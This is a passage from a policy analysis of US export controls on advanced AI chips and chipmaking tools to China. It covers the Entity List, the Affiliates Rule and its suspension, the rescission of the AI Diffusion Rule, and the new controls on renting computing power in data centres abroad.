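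There seem to be no published figures for what they bought. SiliconANGLE (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, described Inspur as a major customer for Nvidia chips at the time of the second listing. This suggests the caution of March 2023 did not last, or at least did not keep Nvidia's chips out of Inspur's servers.

From 25 March 2025, the six subsidiaries needed a licence for everything covered by the EAR, and BIS said it would deny their applications. Goods already on their way had until 24 April to arrive. The listing came only 15 days before the government's letter to Nvidia restricted H20 sales to all of China.

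BIS has not explained the two-year wait, and the listing procedure did not require it. The committee can add a name by majority vote, and the rule that listed the subsidiaries did not count as significant, so it did not need White House review. The old standard required evidence about each subsidiary, which officials may have needed time to collect. They may also have had other priorities, or hoped that the warning to suppliers would be enough.

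### SiEn and Pensun

Listed companies can also obtain goods through firms they don't own. For example, unused American tools belonging to the chipmakers SiEn and Pensun later went to SMIC. Allen reports that SiEn and Pensun both denied any affiliation with Huawei. The tools etch, deposit and inspect the thin layers of a chip. BIS restricted them only for certain users and uses, so suppliers could often sell them without a licence to firms making only chips less advanced than 14 nanometres.

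According to Allen, the companies negotiated the sale to SMIC in the last quarter of 2024 and completed it in the first quarter of 2025. SMIC then expected to reach 50,000 wafers a month on its 7-nanometre line by the end of 2025. If SMIC used all that capacity for Huawei's Ascend 910C, it could make millions of the chips a year, although it has other products to make and customers to serve.

Unnamed industry sources told Allen they had the impression that all the tools SMIC wanted had reached its factory, but they gave him no documentary evidence. If they are right, an ownership check would probably not have revealed the problem. BIS could have prevented the original purchases by restricting the tools for all of China.

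*Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, describes a similar weakness in controls on lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Chinese chipmakers were aggressively buying advanced machines that the rules barred only specific companies from buying. McGuire (2025), the former State Department official, argued more generally in testimony to Congress that controls on named companies could not keep up with China's rapid construction of chip factories and its complex corporate structures.

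### How the Affiliates Rule counts ownership

BIS adopted the Treasury's 50% threshold, partly because many exporters already had systems for checking it. The rule covered foreign companies in any country, and it also applied to subsidiaries of companies on a separate list of military users. It extended the Entity List's restrictions to more than 20,000 additional companies, according to The Wire China (2025). At the 2023 rate of 465 additions a year, BIS would have needed about 43 years to list that many by name.

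Exporters have to add up the stakes of all listed owners. They also have to follow ownership down a chain, because a company that falls under the rule counts as a restricted owner of the companies below it. BIS illustrated this with two listed companies, A and B, which own 35% and 15% of company C. The table adds two more companies, E and F, to show what the rule leaves out.

| Company | Owners | Restricted? | Listed companies' economic share |
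|---|---|---|---|
| C | A 35%, B 15%, unlisted owners 50% | Yes | 50% |
| D | C 50%, unlisted owners 50% | Yes | 25% |
| E | A 49%, unlisted owners 51% | No | 49% |
| F | E 100% | No | 49% |

C reaches the threshold because 35% and 15% make 50%. D is also restricted because C owns half of it, even though A and B's combined economic share in D is only 25%. If D owned half of another company, the rule would cover that company too, although A and B's share would be only 12.5%. But A can hold 49% of both E and F without either being restricted.

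C is also subject to the strictest terms that apply to any of its listed owners. In BIS's example, suppliers need a licence to send A anything covered by the EAR, and applications face a presumption of denial. For B, they need a licence only for goods on the control list, and applications are reviewed case by case. A's terms apply to C, and would even if A held the 15% stake and B the 35%.

The exporter has to work out who owns its customer. If it knows that the customer has a listed owner but can't establish the size of the stake, it must find out, apply for a licence or find an exception that applies. If it doesn't know about the listed owner, it can still be liable, though BIS takes the exporter's knowledge into account when setting a penalty. BIS also asked exporters to be careful with customers that share board members with listed companies or in which listed companies hold large minority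 stakes.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had apparently been working on the text for some time. The rule's docket number is 250509-0083. If the first six digits are a date, as they appear to be in other BIS rules, the last stage before the rule took effect lasted 143 days, compared with about two weeks or less for the three rules discussed earlier. BIS classified the rule as not significant, so a formal White House review should not have caused the delay. The government may have held back a nearly finished rule for much of the summer, but a docket number is weak evidence for that.

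### The cost of checking, and what the rule misses

Exporters objected mainly to the work involved. A note on Mondaq, a website that carries law firms' articles, warned exporters that they would need to investigate customers with even a minority owner on the lists. The government's public screening list would no longer contain every restricted company, and many Chinese firms do not publish their shareholders. A small exporter might have to pay a data company to trace owners through several countries, and could still be punished if the data were wrong.

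BIS accepted that the checks would take more time and money, but argued that companies should already be doing them for Treasury sanctions. This is only partly convincing, because the Entity List includes many companies that are not under Treasury sanctions. An exporter's existing software may be able to trace ownership, but the exporter would have to trace those companies' holdings as well.

The rule also gave exporters little time to prepare, since it took effect on the day BIS released it, although goods already in transit had until 29 October. A temporary licence, due to expire about two months after the rule took effect, let exporters keep dealing with certain affiliates in allied countries and with joint ventures that had American or allied partners. BIS suspended the rule before that licence expired, so the rule never fully applied to those affiliates.

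When BIS suspended the rule, it estimated that it would receive 245 fewer licence applications over the year, a small number compared with 20,000 companies. Perhaps most of the affiliates bought nothing that needed a licence, or BIS assumed that exporters would drop these customers rather than apply for licences they expected to be denied. Either way, the number of applications is a poor measure of the cost of checking ownership.

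The rule would also have missed some important buyers. Asia Times describes a New York Times investigation of Aivres, a Californian server maker affiliated with Inspur. From April 2024 to February 2026, Aivres shipped at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia. Over $3 billion of that was computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200. The computers ultimately served Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba. Nvidia said it sells only to well-known partners that work with it to comply with export rules.

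The Affiliates Rule would not have restricted Aivres. Inspur reportedly held only 33% of it by November 2025, below the rule's 50% threshold, and the rule applied only to foreign companies anyway. Aivres had been a wholly owned subsidiary of Inspur's Shenzhen-listed company in 2023, so its case shows that a company's ownership can change while its business continues. The change isn't evidence that Inspur was trying to avoid the threshold, because the listed company had stopped mentioning Aivres in its annual report by April 2024, well before BIS published the rule.

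Aivres may not be an isolated case. CBS News reported in *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) that at least two of Nvidia's Californian customers had Chinese owners.

Companies can avoid an ownership threshold, like a performance limit, by staying just below it. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below BIS's chip limits, and a listed company can sell shares in a subsidiary until it owns less than 50%. BIS asked for comments on whether to lower the threshold, and kept the power to list companies below it by name. A lower threshold would require the listed owner to sell more shares to avoid it, but it would also cover more companies in which the owner has little influence.

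These numbers overstate how much the subsidiary gap matters for the most advanced chips, because countrywide controls on China already cover Chinese subsidiaries and a separate test covers buyers abroad whose ultimate parent is in China. The gap matters more for chipmaking tools, ordinary server parts and chips just below the limits.

### A finished rule as a bargaining term

The rule angered Beijing. The Wire China placed it at the centre of a sudden deterioration in US-China relations in October 2025. On 30 October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on Fox Business that the Trump administration had agreed to suspend the rule, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff. In exchange, China suspended its licensing regime for exports of rare earths, according to Dibble, of the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. Manufacturers need these metals for powerful magnets, electronics and weapons.

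The comment period on the Affiliates Rule closed the day before Bessent's announcement. BIS received 29 comments but said in the suspension notice that it had not considered them. Officially, then, exporters' complaints about compliance costs do not explain the suspension. BIS did not withdraw its finding that the old standard was inadequate, and it said it would continue to evaluate the national security risks from unlisted affiliates during the pause.

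This delay differs from the ones over the A800 and the H20 because BIS had already found the gap, written the rule and put it into force. Better intelligence or faster drafting would not have shortened it. The government kept the gap open because it could use the rule to bargain.

The administration had a reasonable case for the exchange. A shortage of rare earths could have shut American factories quickly, while the harm from unlisted subsidiaries builds up gradually. The threat was credible because China had already stopped rare earth exports once that year, after the Commerce Department's guidance on Huawei's chips. The suspension also left the text of the rule intact. *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) pointed out to exporters that BIS had set the rule to return automatically on 10 November 2026. The control would therefore return without a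 new rule being drafted or approved, unless the government acted to keep the gap open.

The drawbacks are harder to see. If China introduced its restrictions in response to the Affiliates Rule, the exchange mostly returned both countries to their September positions and reopened the gap. It also gave Beijing reason to believe that it could get an American control suspended by restricting something American companies need. Listed companies now knew what the rule said and when it was due to return. They could use the year to stock up through subsidiaries, reduce their stakes or set up companies in the United States. Huawei had only about six months' warning of the memory controls and, by most accounts, used it well.

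The legally distinct standard applies again during the suspension, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). BIS can still list subsidiaries individually, as it did with Inspur's, and punish exporters who knowingly supply a listed parent. But if CSIS is right that the government paused nearly all export control actions affecting China after the Busan meeting, officials were unlikely to use the slower method of listing subsidiaries one at a time.

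On 5 November 2026, five days before the restrictions were due to return, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed an extension of their suspension to 10 January 2027. It gave no policy reason and again put off addressing the public comments.

China's announcements were more informative. On 9 November, its commerce ministry extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations for two months, which it said implemented the consensus from an eighth round of trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reported that the ministry also extended, for the same period, its suspension of measures against American companies on its "unreliable entity list", which bars them from trading with China or making new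 investments there. The matching periods strongly suggest that the two governments had agreed on them.

By January, the Affiliates Rule will have been suspended for 14 months, about ten times as long as it was in force. The restrictions will then return unless BIS extends the suspension again or withdraws the rule.

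## The AI Diffusion Rule and the gap its non-enforcement left

BIS keeps lists of companies that face export restrictions. Since November 2023, it has also required exporters to get a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the buyer itself is in Malaysia or Japan. In January 2025, BIS moved this requirement into a much larger regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. Four months later it announced that it would not enforce that regulation, and it took another year to tell exporters that the requirement still applied.

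| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 November 2023 | The ultimate-parent test takes effect |
| 13 January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule takes effect and moves the test |
| 13 May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the rule |
| 15 May 2025 | Companies would have had to start complying |
| 26 February 2026 | BIS sends a partial rescission to the White House |
| 13 March 2026 | BIS withdraws it |
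| 29 May 2026 | Date on an anonymous paper about the gap |
| 31 May 2026 | BIS issues guidance that the test still applies |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule |

### A worldwide licence requirement

Before 2025, exporters needed a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China, Russia and some other countries, including parts of the Middle East and Central Asia. In the last full week of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* extended the requirement to the whole world. Exceptions and quotas determined how easily each country could get chips. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes three groups of countries.

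| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 18 close partners, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan | No cap |
| Tier 2 | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland and Singapore | A cap for each country, equal to about 50,000 H100s through 2027 |
| Tier 3 | China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo | Presumption of denial |

BIS set the caps in total processing performance, so a country could import fewer chips as chips became faster. CSIS calculates that 50,000 H100s are equivalent to about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or 13,000 of the later GB300. Each cap also covered the whole period, so a country that reached it in 2025 could import no more chips under it until after 2027.

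Companies had several ways to get chips beyond a Tier 2 country's cap. A buyer in Tier 2 could acquire the equivalent of up to 1,699 H100s without a licence, and these did not count towards the cap. A Tier 2 company that met strict security standards could apply to install up to about 100,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and 320,000 by the end of 2027. American companies could get a general authorisation to build data centres abroad if they kept at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country.

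The rule also restricted exports of model weights, which are a model's parameters. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model without repeating the training. The control applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which CSIS put at ten times the amount used for GPT-4 and its rivals. It exempted models whose developers publish the weights.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and until January 2026 to meet the basic security standards for approved data centres, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The comment period also ended on 15 May.

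### The argument over the caps

The main argument for the rule was that the United States could not watch every data centre in the world. Chinese buyers were increasingly getting chips through third countries, and American companies wanted to build wherever power was cheap. The rule would have left fewer spare chips in circulation and kept most large clusters with companies that officials had vetted. It would also have removed a weakness of the ultimate-parent test, which works only if the exporter finds out who owns the buyer. Under a worldwide licence requirement, a Chinese company that hid its ownership would still have needed a licensing officer to approve a large order.

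American companies and Tier 2 countries objected to the rule. Oracle, an American cloud company, had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have taken it over the 7% limit, and one of its executives attacked the rule in a series of posts. Malaysia had the most to lose, because its data-centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. Poland and the Baltic states, which strongly support American security policy, were in Tier 2 along with Yemen.

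CSIS thought the longer-term risk was that Tier 2 countries would stop relying on American technology. They might jointly develop their own or turn to openly published models, a field in which China was becoming the leader. The rule did help some Tier 2 countries. Buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had previously needed a licence for any purchase, and could now buy small quantities without one.

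These are substantial objections to the caps and the paperwork, but none of them concerns the ultimate-parent test, which had already applied for 14 months when BIS issued the rule. BIS could have dropped the caps and kept the test, and it later said it had done so.

### Non-enforcement by press release

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it had told its officials not to enforce the rule. According to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025), BIS said the rule stifled innovation, was too complex and damaged diplomatic relations. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks, quotes BIS's complaint that the rule had downgraded dozens of countries "to second-tier status". Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported that BIS promised to publish a formal rescission,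 and a replacement "in the future".

The announcement did not change the regulations. BIS wrote in one version of it that the Commerce Department had "announced" a rescission and in a second version that the department had "initiated" one. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the department later explained that it had only begun the process and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. Six days after the announcement, the law firm Crowell & Moring incorrectly told clients that BIS had "formally rescinded" the rule.

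The formal step took another 18 months. BIS sent a partial rescission to the White House in February 2026 but withdrew it 15 days later (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). If that text would have restored the ultimate-parent test to its old place, the withdrawal delayed the restoration by about two and a half months.

Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked GAO whether an agency could set a rule aside this way without telling Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before it can take effect, and Congress then has 60 days to reject it by a special procedure. Commerce argued that its announcement only told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. But GAO found that Commerce was acting as though it had already rescinded the rule, and concluded on 12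 May 2026 that the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress.

GAO's decision describes the conditions in which the ultimate-parent test came into doubt, though GAO did not examine the test itself. For a year, the published regulations differed from what officials enforced, and companies had only a press release to explain the difference. Pillsbury, another law firm, wrote that this left companies to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance.

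### How the test came into doubt

The doubt arose in four steps. BIS describes the first three in its May 2026 guidance, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) gives a similar account of the move.

1. On 17 November 2023, the ultimate-parent test took effect in section 744.23 of the EAR, as a control on particular buyers. It covered AI chips in both the upper and the lower performance band.
2. In January 2025, BIS took the upper band out of that section and put it into section 742.6, as part of the new worldwide requirement. A requirement that covered every buyer abroad also covered the Chinese-owned ones.
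3. In May 2025, BIS told its officials not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
4. An exporter who then opened section 744.23 found the test only for the weaker chips. For the stronger ones there was only the worldwide requirement in section 742.6, which BIS had said it would not enforce.

This mattered for countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, to which exporters could sell without a licence before 2025. Sales to China itself needed a licence throughout.

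The argument that the test had lapsed has two weaknesses. First, it works only if the exporter accepts the AI Diffusion Rule's removal of the old test but ignores the worldwide requirement that replaced it. If the exporter ignored the whole rule, the test would still be in section 744.23, and if the exporter followed the whole rule, the worldwide requirement would cover the sale. Second, the result would have been odd, because a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary would have faced restrictions on weaker chips but none on the most powerful ones.

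Still, exporters had a reason to read the rules this way. BIS had removed the old test from the published text through the AI Diffusion Rule, and the instruction not to enforce that rule did not restore the test.

Other BIS documents from the same day could be read either way. In a list of warning signs that Crowell & Moring reproduces, BIS told exporters to be suspicious if they could not find out whether a customer's ultimate parent was in China. It also told them to check the ownership of every new customer, which suggests that BIS still considered Chinese ownership important. But in the same list, BIS told exporters to warn customers that the chips would need a licence for certain destinations, and did not mention Chinese-owned buyers elsewhere.

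### Closing the gap in a weekend

An unsigned paper written on Friday 29 May 2026 circulated in Washington, claiming that "the floodgates have quietly opened". BIS responded that Sunday with a one-page notice, *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). BIS wrote that it had recently received questions about whether it was still enforcing the 2023 license requirement for the most powerful chips, and that "the answer is yes". BIS explained that the requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so the non-enforcement policy covered only sales to buyers without a headquarters or parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

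In the notice, BIS also told "bona fide" data centre operators that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require them to stop using or servicing chips they already had.

BIS therefore needed at most two days to write and publish the remedy after the paper drew attention to the problem. The remedy did not require new limits, a White House review or talks with allies. BIS could have published almost the same page on 13 May 2025, alongside the three other guidance documents it released that day.

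It is less clear when officials first knew of the problem. BIS described the questions only as recent, but a note on the guidance by the law firm Crowell & Moring traces exporters' uncertainty to the May 2025 announcement. If companies put their questions to BIS during that year, officials knew long before the paper appeared. Even if companies kept quiet because the doubt suited them, BIS could have found the problem by rereading its own regulations.

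### Did the gap exist?

BIS maintains that there was never a gap. A spokesperson told Reuters that the guidance clarified requirements "in place since 2023". Lawyers interviewed for *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) also called it a clarification and expected it to have limited effects. China's commerce ministry, however, accused the United States of abusing export controls.

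Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, said that Chinese subsidiaries had been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence and that the guidance closed this loophole. He wrote on social media that Chinese companies had been buying the chips, "very likely at scale", Freifeld and Potkin reported.

Some officials apparently shared his view of the law. The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* reports that officials worried Chinese companies had legally bought servers with Blackwell chips through subsidiaries abroad. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, describes a week of argument inside the administration over whether its policy had left the gap open. These accounts are second-hand and the officials are unnamed, but if people inside the government could not agree on what the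 rule required, a distributor in Singapore could hardly have been expected to know.

The concession to data centres is evidence that BIS believed, as it claimed, that the requirement had never lapsed. General Prohibition 10 bars anyone from using, servicing or reselling goods they know were exported in violation of the rules, and BIS had invoked it in May 2025 against anyone in the world who used Huawei's Ascend chips. The operators needed permission to keep running their chips only if the sales to Chinese subsidiaries were violations, in which case they could have been breaking the law every day they left the chips on. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) similarly infers that American firms had sold the chips illicitly.

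BIS was much more lenient than its legal position required. It referred companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations, but let them keep using the chips without setting an end date. It may have doubted that it could punish companies for relying on an ambiguity it had created, and it may also have wanted to avoid shutting down data centres that served other customers. The leniency made past purchases almost as useful to the buyers as lawful ones.

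BIS probably had the better legal argument, since its reading makes sense of the rules as a whole. But a requirement that some exporters and officials believed had lapsed could not reliably stop sales. The year therefore counts as a delay when estimating how long a control takes to stop sales, even if every sale in that year was illegal.

BIS's later actions did not clarify its position. In April 2026, a final rule from BIS (2026) postponed a deadline in the foundry rule and cited section 742.6 as though it were in normal use, which supports the view that the section had never lapsed. In November, BIS declared that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". Yet its May guidance had relied on the paragraph to which that rule moved the test.

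### Twelve months or eighteen

The gap lasted 383 days, from the announcement on 13 May 2025 to the guidance on 31 May 2026, or 381 days if counted from the compliance date of 15 May 2025.

Reuters wrote of "the year" in which the administration left the gap open, and FDD of "over a year", both of which fit the dates. Tech Times's figure of roughly 18 months, counted from the May 2025 decision, cannot be right, because that period would end in November 2026, five months after the article appeared. Even if the gap had opened on 13 January 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule moved the test, it would have lasted only 16 and a half months.

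The 18-month figure does fit the formal rescission, which came 555 days after the announcement, but exporters had already had clear guidance on Chinese-owned buyers for months.

### How many chips went through

The only published estimate puts the number of exported chips in the hundreds of thousands. It comes from one unnamed person, whom Freifeld and Potkin describe as a chip industry source with deep knowledge of the supply chain. Reuters itself reported that the number was unclear, and there is no public breakdown by seller, buyer or country.

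Nvidia's response is a reason to doubt the estimate. A company official told Reuters that the guidance changed nothing for Nvidia because the Commerce Department had already imposed a licence requirement on it by letter. If that is accurate, Nvidia itself could not lawfully have shipped these chips to Chinese subsidiaries without a licence, however section 742.6 was interpreted.

The letter binds only Nvidia, so it does not settle the matter. Many customers buy Nvidia's chips inside servers that other companies build and sell, and the officials were reportedly worried about servers. A server maker or distributor without a letter of its own had to rely on the published rules. Nvidia has not published the letter, so outsiders can't tell whether it also required Nvidia to check where its customers would resell the chips. AMD did not immediately answer Reuters' questions.

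Power supply gives a rough check on whether the number is possible. CSIS, using data from SemiAnalysis, reported that ByteDance was expected to lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. The newest sites there could supply up to 130 kilowatts to each rack of servers, and Nvidia's largest Blackwell racks hold 72 chips:

628,000 ÷ 130 × 72 ≈ 348,000 chips

One Chinese company could therefore have housed hundreds of thousands of chips in one country. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that ByteDance filled all the space with the densest racks and that none of the power went to cooling. The forecast was also for 2027, after the gap had closed in May 2026.

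Capacity also doesn't show who owned the chips. The ultimate-parent test applied if ByteDance bought servers and installed them in a rented building, but not if it rented time on servers owned by a Malaysian company, because then the buyer was not Chinese. FDD points out that orders to Southeast Asia surged during the year, but either arrangement would have produced that surge. A total for the region therefore overstates what went through this gap, perhaps by a lot.

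Some Chinese subsidiaries probably bought chips in this period, since they had a strong incentive and at least some officials thought the purchases were legal. They may have bought hundreds of thousands, but the evidence for that is weak. Better evidence may come from companies that report their own sales to BIS, though a company that believes its sales were lawful has little reason to report them.

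### What BIS kept in November 2026

BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in the same interim final rule that restricted remote use of chips in foreign data centres. The new rule ended the worldwide licence requirement, and with it the arrangement that had put the ultimate-parent test in doubt, but the test stayed in force.

The control on model weights disappeared, along with several licence exceptions BIS had created for the three-tier system. BIS kept two parts of the old rule, according to Morrison Foerster. One is an exception for manufacturing, which helps companies move chips between factories in different countries. The other is the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips.

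BIS also brought back a narrower version of the worldwide licence requirement. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to anyone in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. Exporters must still report these exempt sales. BIS chose the five countries because it saw an unacceptable risk that chips sent there would end up elsewhere.

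For these countries, the new requirement addresses the main weakness of the ultimate-parent test. A seller in Singapore who cannot trace a customer's owners no longer has to decide whether the customer has a Chinese parent, because the sale needs a licence unless the customer is American. To get around the rule, a Chinese company would have to pass as an American one or deceive the licensing officers as well as the seller. Outside the five countries and those where sales already needed a licence, the control still depends on how well the exporter investigates its customer.

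The burden falls on buyers with no connection to China. A Malaysian university or a Brazilian bank now has to wait for a licence that a Swiss or Polish one does not need, although the AI Diffusion Rule would have capped all four countries. American cloud companies can build in Malaysia without a licence while their local competitors cannot, which may revive the complaint about second-tier status. But BIS set no national quotas, which were the most unpopular feature of the old rule.

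Chinese buyers may respond by moving their purchases to a sixth country. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, so officials would not need to design a new control. BIS also warned that governments tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or a lower standing in the export control system.

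## Chips used remotely through data centres abroad

A Chinese company can train a model on chips it doesn't own by renting time in a data centre in Malaysia or Japan, then sending its data and downloading the result over the internet. The October 2022 controls left this lawful because they applied to shipments of chips, and a rented chip stays where it is. BIS restricted the practice on 19 November 2026, 1,490 days (49 months) after the first chip limits took effect. It had asked for public comments on cloud access in October 2023, so officials knew about the gap for at least 37 of those months.

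### Why renting was not an export

In January 2009, BIS concluded in an advisory opinion, a written answer about how its rules apply, that selling computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the EAR. It reaffirmed this view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley. The EAR cover goods, software and technology, and a company that rents out computing time sends its customer none of these. BIS similarly reasoned that no export occurred if a foreign user ran a program on an American server without being able to download the code.

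The opinion made sense for the cloud services of 2009. Customers mostly rented ordinary processors for websites and storage, and a Chinese company could usually buy similar processors without a licence. With AI chips, officials want to deny access to the computing itself, which a customer can use just as well remotely. BIS still left the opinion in place when it wrote the 2022 controls. Wise (2026), a trade lawyer at Crowell & Moring, points out that cloud companies had by then built their compliance systems around it.

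The ultimate-parent test of November 2023 did not help, because it looks only at who buys the chip and not at who rents it.

### What Chinese companies rented

The first public evidence of remote use seems to date from March 2023, when the Financial Times reported that iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company on the Entity List, was renting Nvidia A100s. In June 2024, The Information reported that ByteDance was renting Nvidia chips from the American cloud company Oracle for use inside the United States. TweakTown's *Loophole*, which relays that report, adds that China Telecom had reportedly made similar arrangements with other providers.

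Later reports describe larger deals, mostly in Asia. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, lists several:

- INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre.
- Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 B200s.
- Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.
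- At least 11 Chinese organisations with links to the state sought restricted American technology through cloud services.

Using chips remotely through data centres abroad was legal and done openly. TechSpot reported that a data centre executive in Singapore called it "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted to use the best hardware legally.

Nobody knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent from data centres abroad. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated that it could be between 670,000 and nine million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is a ceiling, because it counts everything available for anyone to rent. King calculated it by taking the 20 million H100-equivalents that chip companies sold from 2022 to 2025 and subtracting sales to China, sales to companies that don't offer cloud services, and the computing that American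 AI developers use. The lower figure comes from reported deals, and King thinks the truth is probably close to it. She cites a simulation by analysts at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, that produced about one million.

Even the lower figure represents more than four times the calculating speed of the million H20s that Chinese companies had in early 2025. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* calculates that 670,000 H100-equivalents would raise China's access to advanced AI computing by about 60%. That percentage depends heavily on how much China already has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and 670,000 is only 24% of that. The two estimates may cover different years or chips.

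INF Tech's 2,300 chips have the calculating speed of about 5,200 H100s, and could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in roughly three weeks. Tan reports a sceptical argument that rentals matter less than the total suggests, because this many chips is enough to adjust a leading model but far too few to train one. That argument holds for the largest models, but not for models the size of V3.

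### Three years of attempts

Officials and members of Congress tried several times to restrict rentals before November 2026.

| Date | Attempt | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | BIS asks for comments on cloud access | BIS published no export control on rentals for over a year |
| January 2024 | The Commerce Department proposes that American cloud companies identify foreign customers | The department seems never to have issued a final rule |
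| September 2024 | The House passes the Remote Access Security Act | The bill stalled in the Senate |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have restricted some rentals | BIS never enforced it |
| 12 January 2026 | The House passes a revised Remote Access Security Act by 369 to 22 | The bill was still waiting in the Senate in November |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS requires Chinese buyers of licensed H200s to screen remote users | The condition applies only to chips that BIS licenses under that policy |

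The customer-identification proposal rested on emergency powers instead of export law. It would have required American companies that rent out computing infrastructure, and their foreign resellers, to verify their foreign customers' identities and report when one trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. This would have shown officials how much Chinese companies were renting, but not stopped them. It also would not have covered a Malaysian or Japanese provider that was not reselling an American service. The department has not explained why it let the proposal lapse. Cloud companies had objected to the cost, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it.

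The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as it regulates exports. BIS could then require licences and impose penalties. The bill has support from both parties, but Tan reports that industry groups and foreign governments worry about giving BIS such sweeping power over an international service.

The House and Senate bills also differ in scope. IAPS reads the Senate bill as covering only the rental of basic computing infrastructure, so a Chinese company could avoid it by training on a platform that the provider manages. The House bill appears to also cover finished software, which could let BIS control access to American AI models. The Commerce Secretary has already used an "is informed" letter to require a licence for foreigners to receive two models from the American developer Anthropic. IAPS finds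 it unclear whether existing law covers remote use of a model.

Passing the bill would not have closed the gap by itself, because BIS would still have had to write a rule.

### How much the legal doubt explains

BIS had long held that it could not control cloud services, and IAPS concludes that BIS needs a new statute to do so. There is good reason to doubt that BIS has this authority over data centres inside the United States, because neither selling a chip to an American company for domestic use nor renting it out afterwards is an export.

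The doubt explains much less in the case of data centres abroad. Tan argues that BIS could always have attached conditions to the export of the chips. BIS attaches such conditions to licences, and exporters did not need a licence to send chips to Malaysia or Singapore, so it would first have had to create a licence requirement. But it had created one for supercomputers in October 2022, based on how the buyer would use the chips. It did the same for data centres in November 2026 under the 2018 Act, without any new power from Congress in between.

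Tan suggests that both administrations held back deliberately. Once they restricted rentals, they could no longer use the threat of a restriction in bargaining. American companies kept a share of the Chinese market while rentals were lawful, and American intelligence agencies may have learned something about Chinese developers from the providers' systems. A new restriction might also have provoked China to retaliate, as it did over the Affiliates Rule. These motives are reasonable, but neither administration has confirmed them. The intelligence argument is also weaker for foreign providers, over which American agencies have less legal power.

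### Section 744.24

BIS's new control, section 744.24 of the EAR, applies to the chips, not to the rental itself. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced AI chips or servers to any data centre abroad if it knows the data centre will provide a significant volume of computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. In the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking. BIS says data centres and chip exporters must check who owns or controls their customers.

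A volume of chips is significant if their combined TPP scores exceed 12,000,000. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot split a large cluster between two connected buildings and count each separately.

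The control also covers later changes of use. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and then starts renting a significant volume to a Chinese company, whoever makes that change needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original export. BIS can require this because the EAR treat a change in how someone uses an item abroad as a transfer. The rule applies to American chips even after a foreign manufacturer has built them into its own servers, however small their share of the servers' value.

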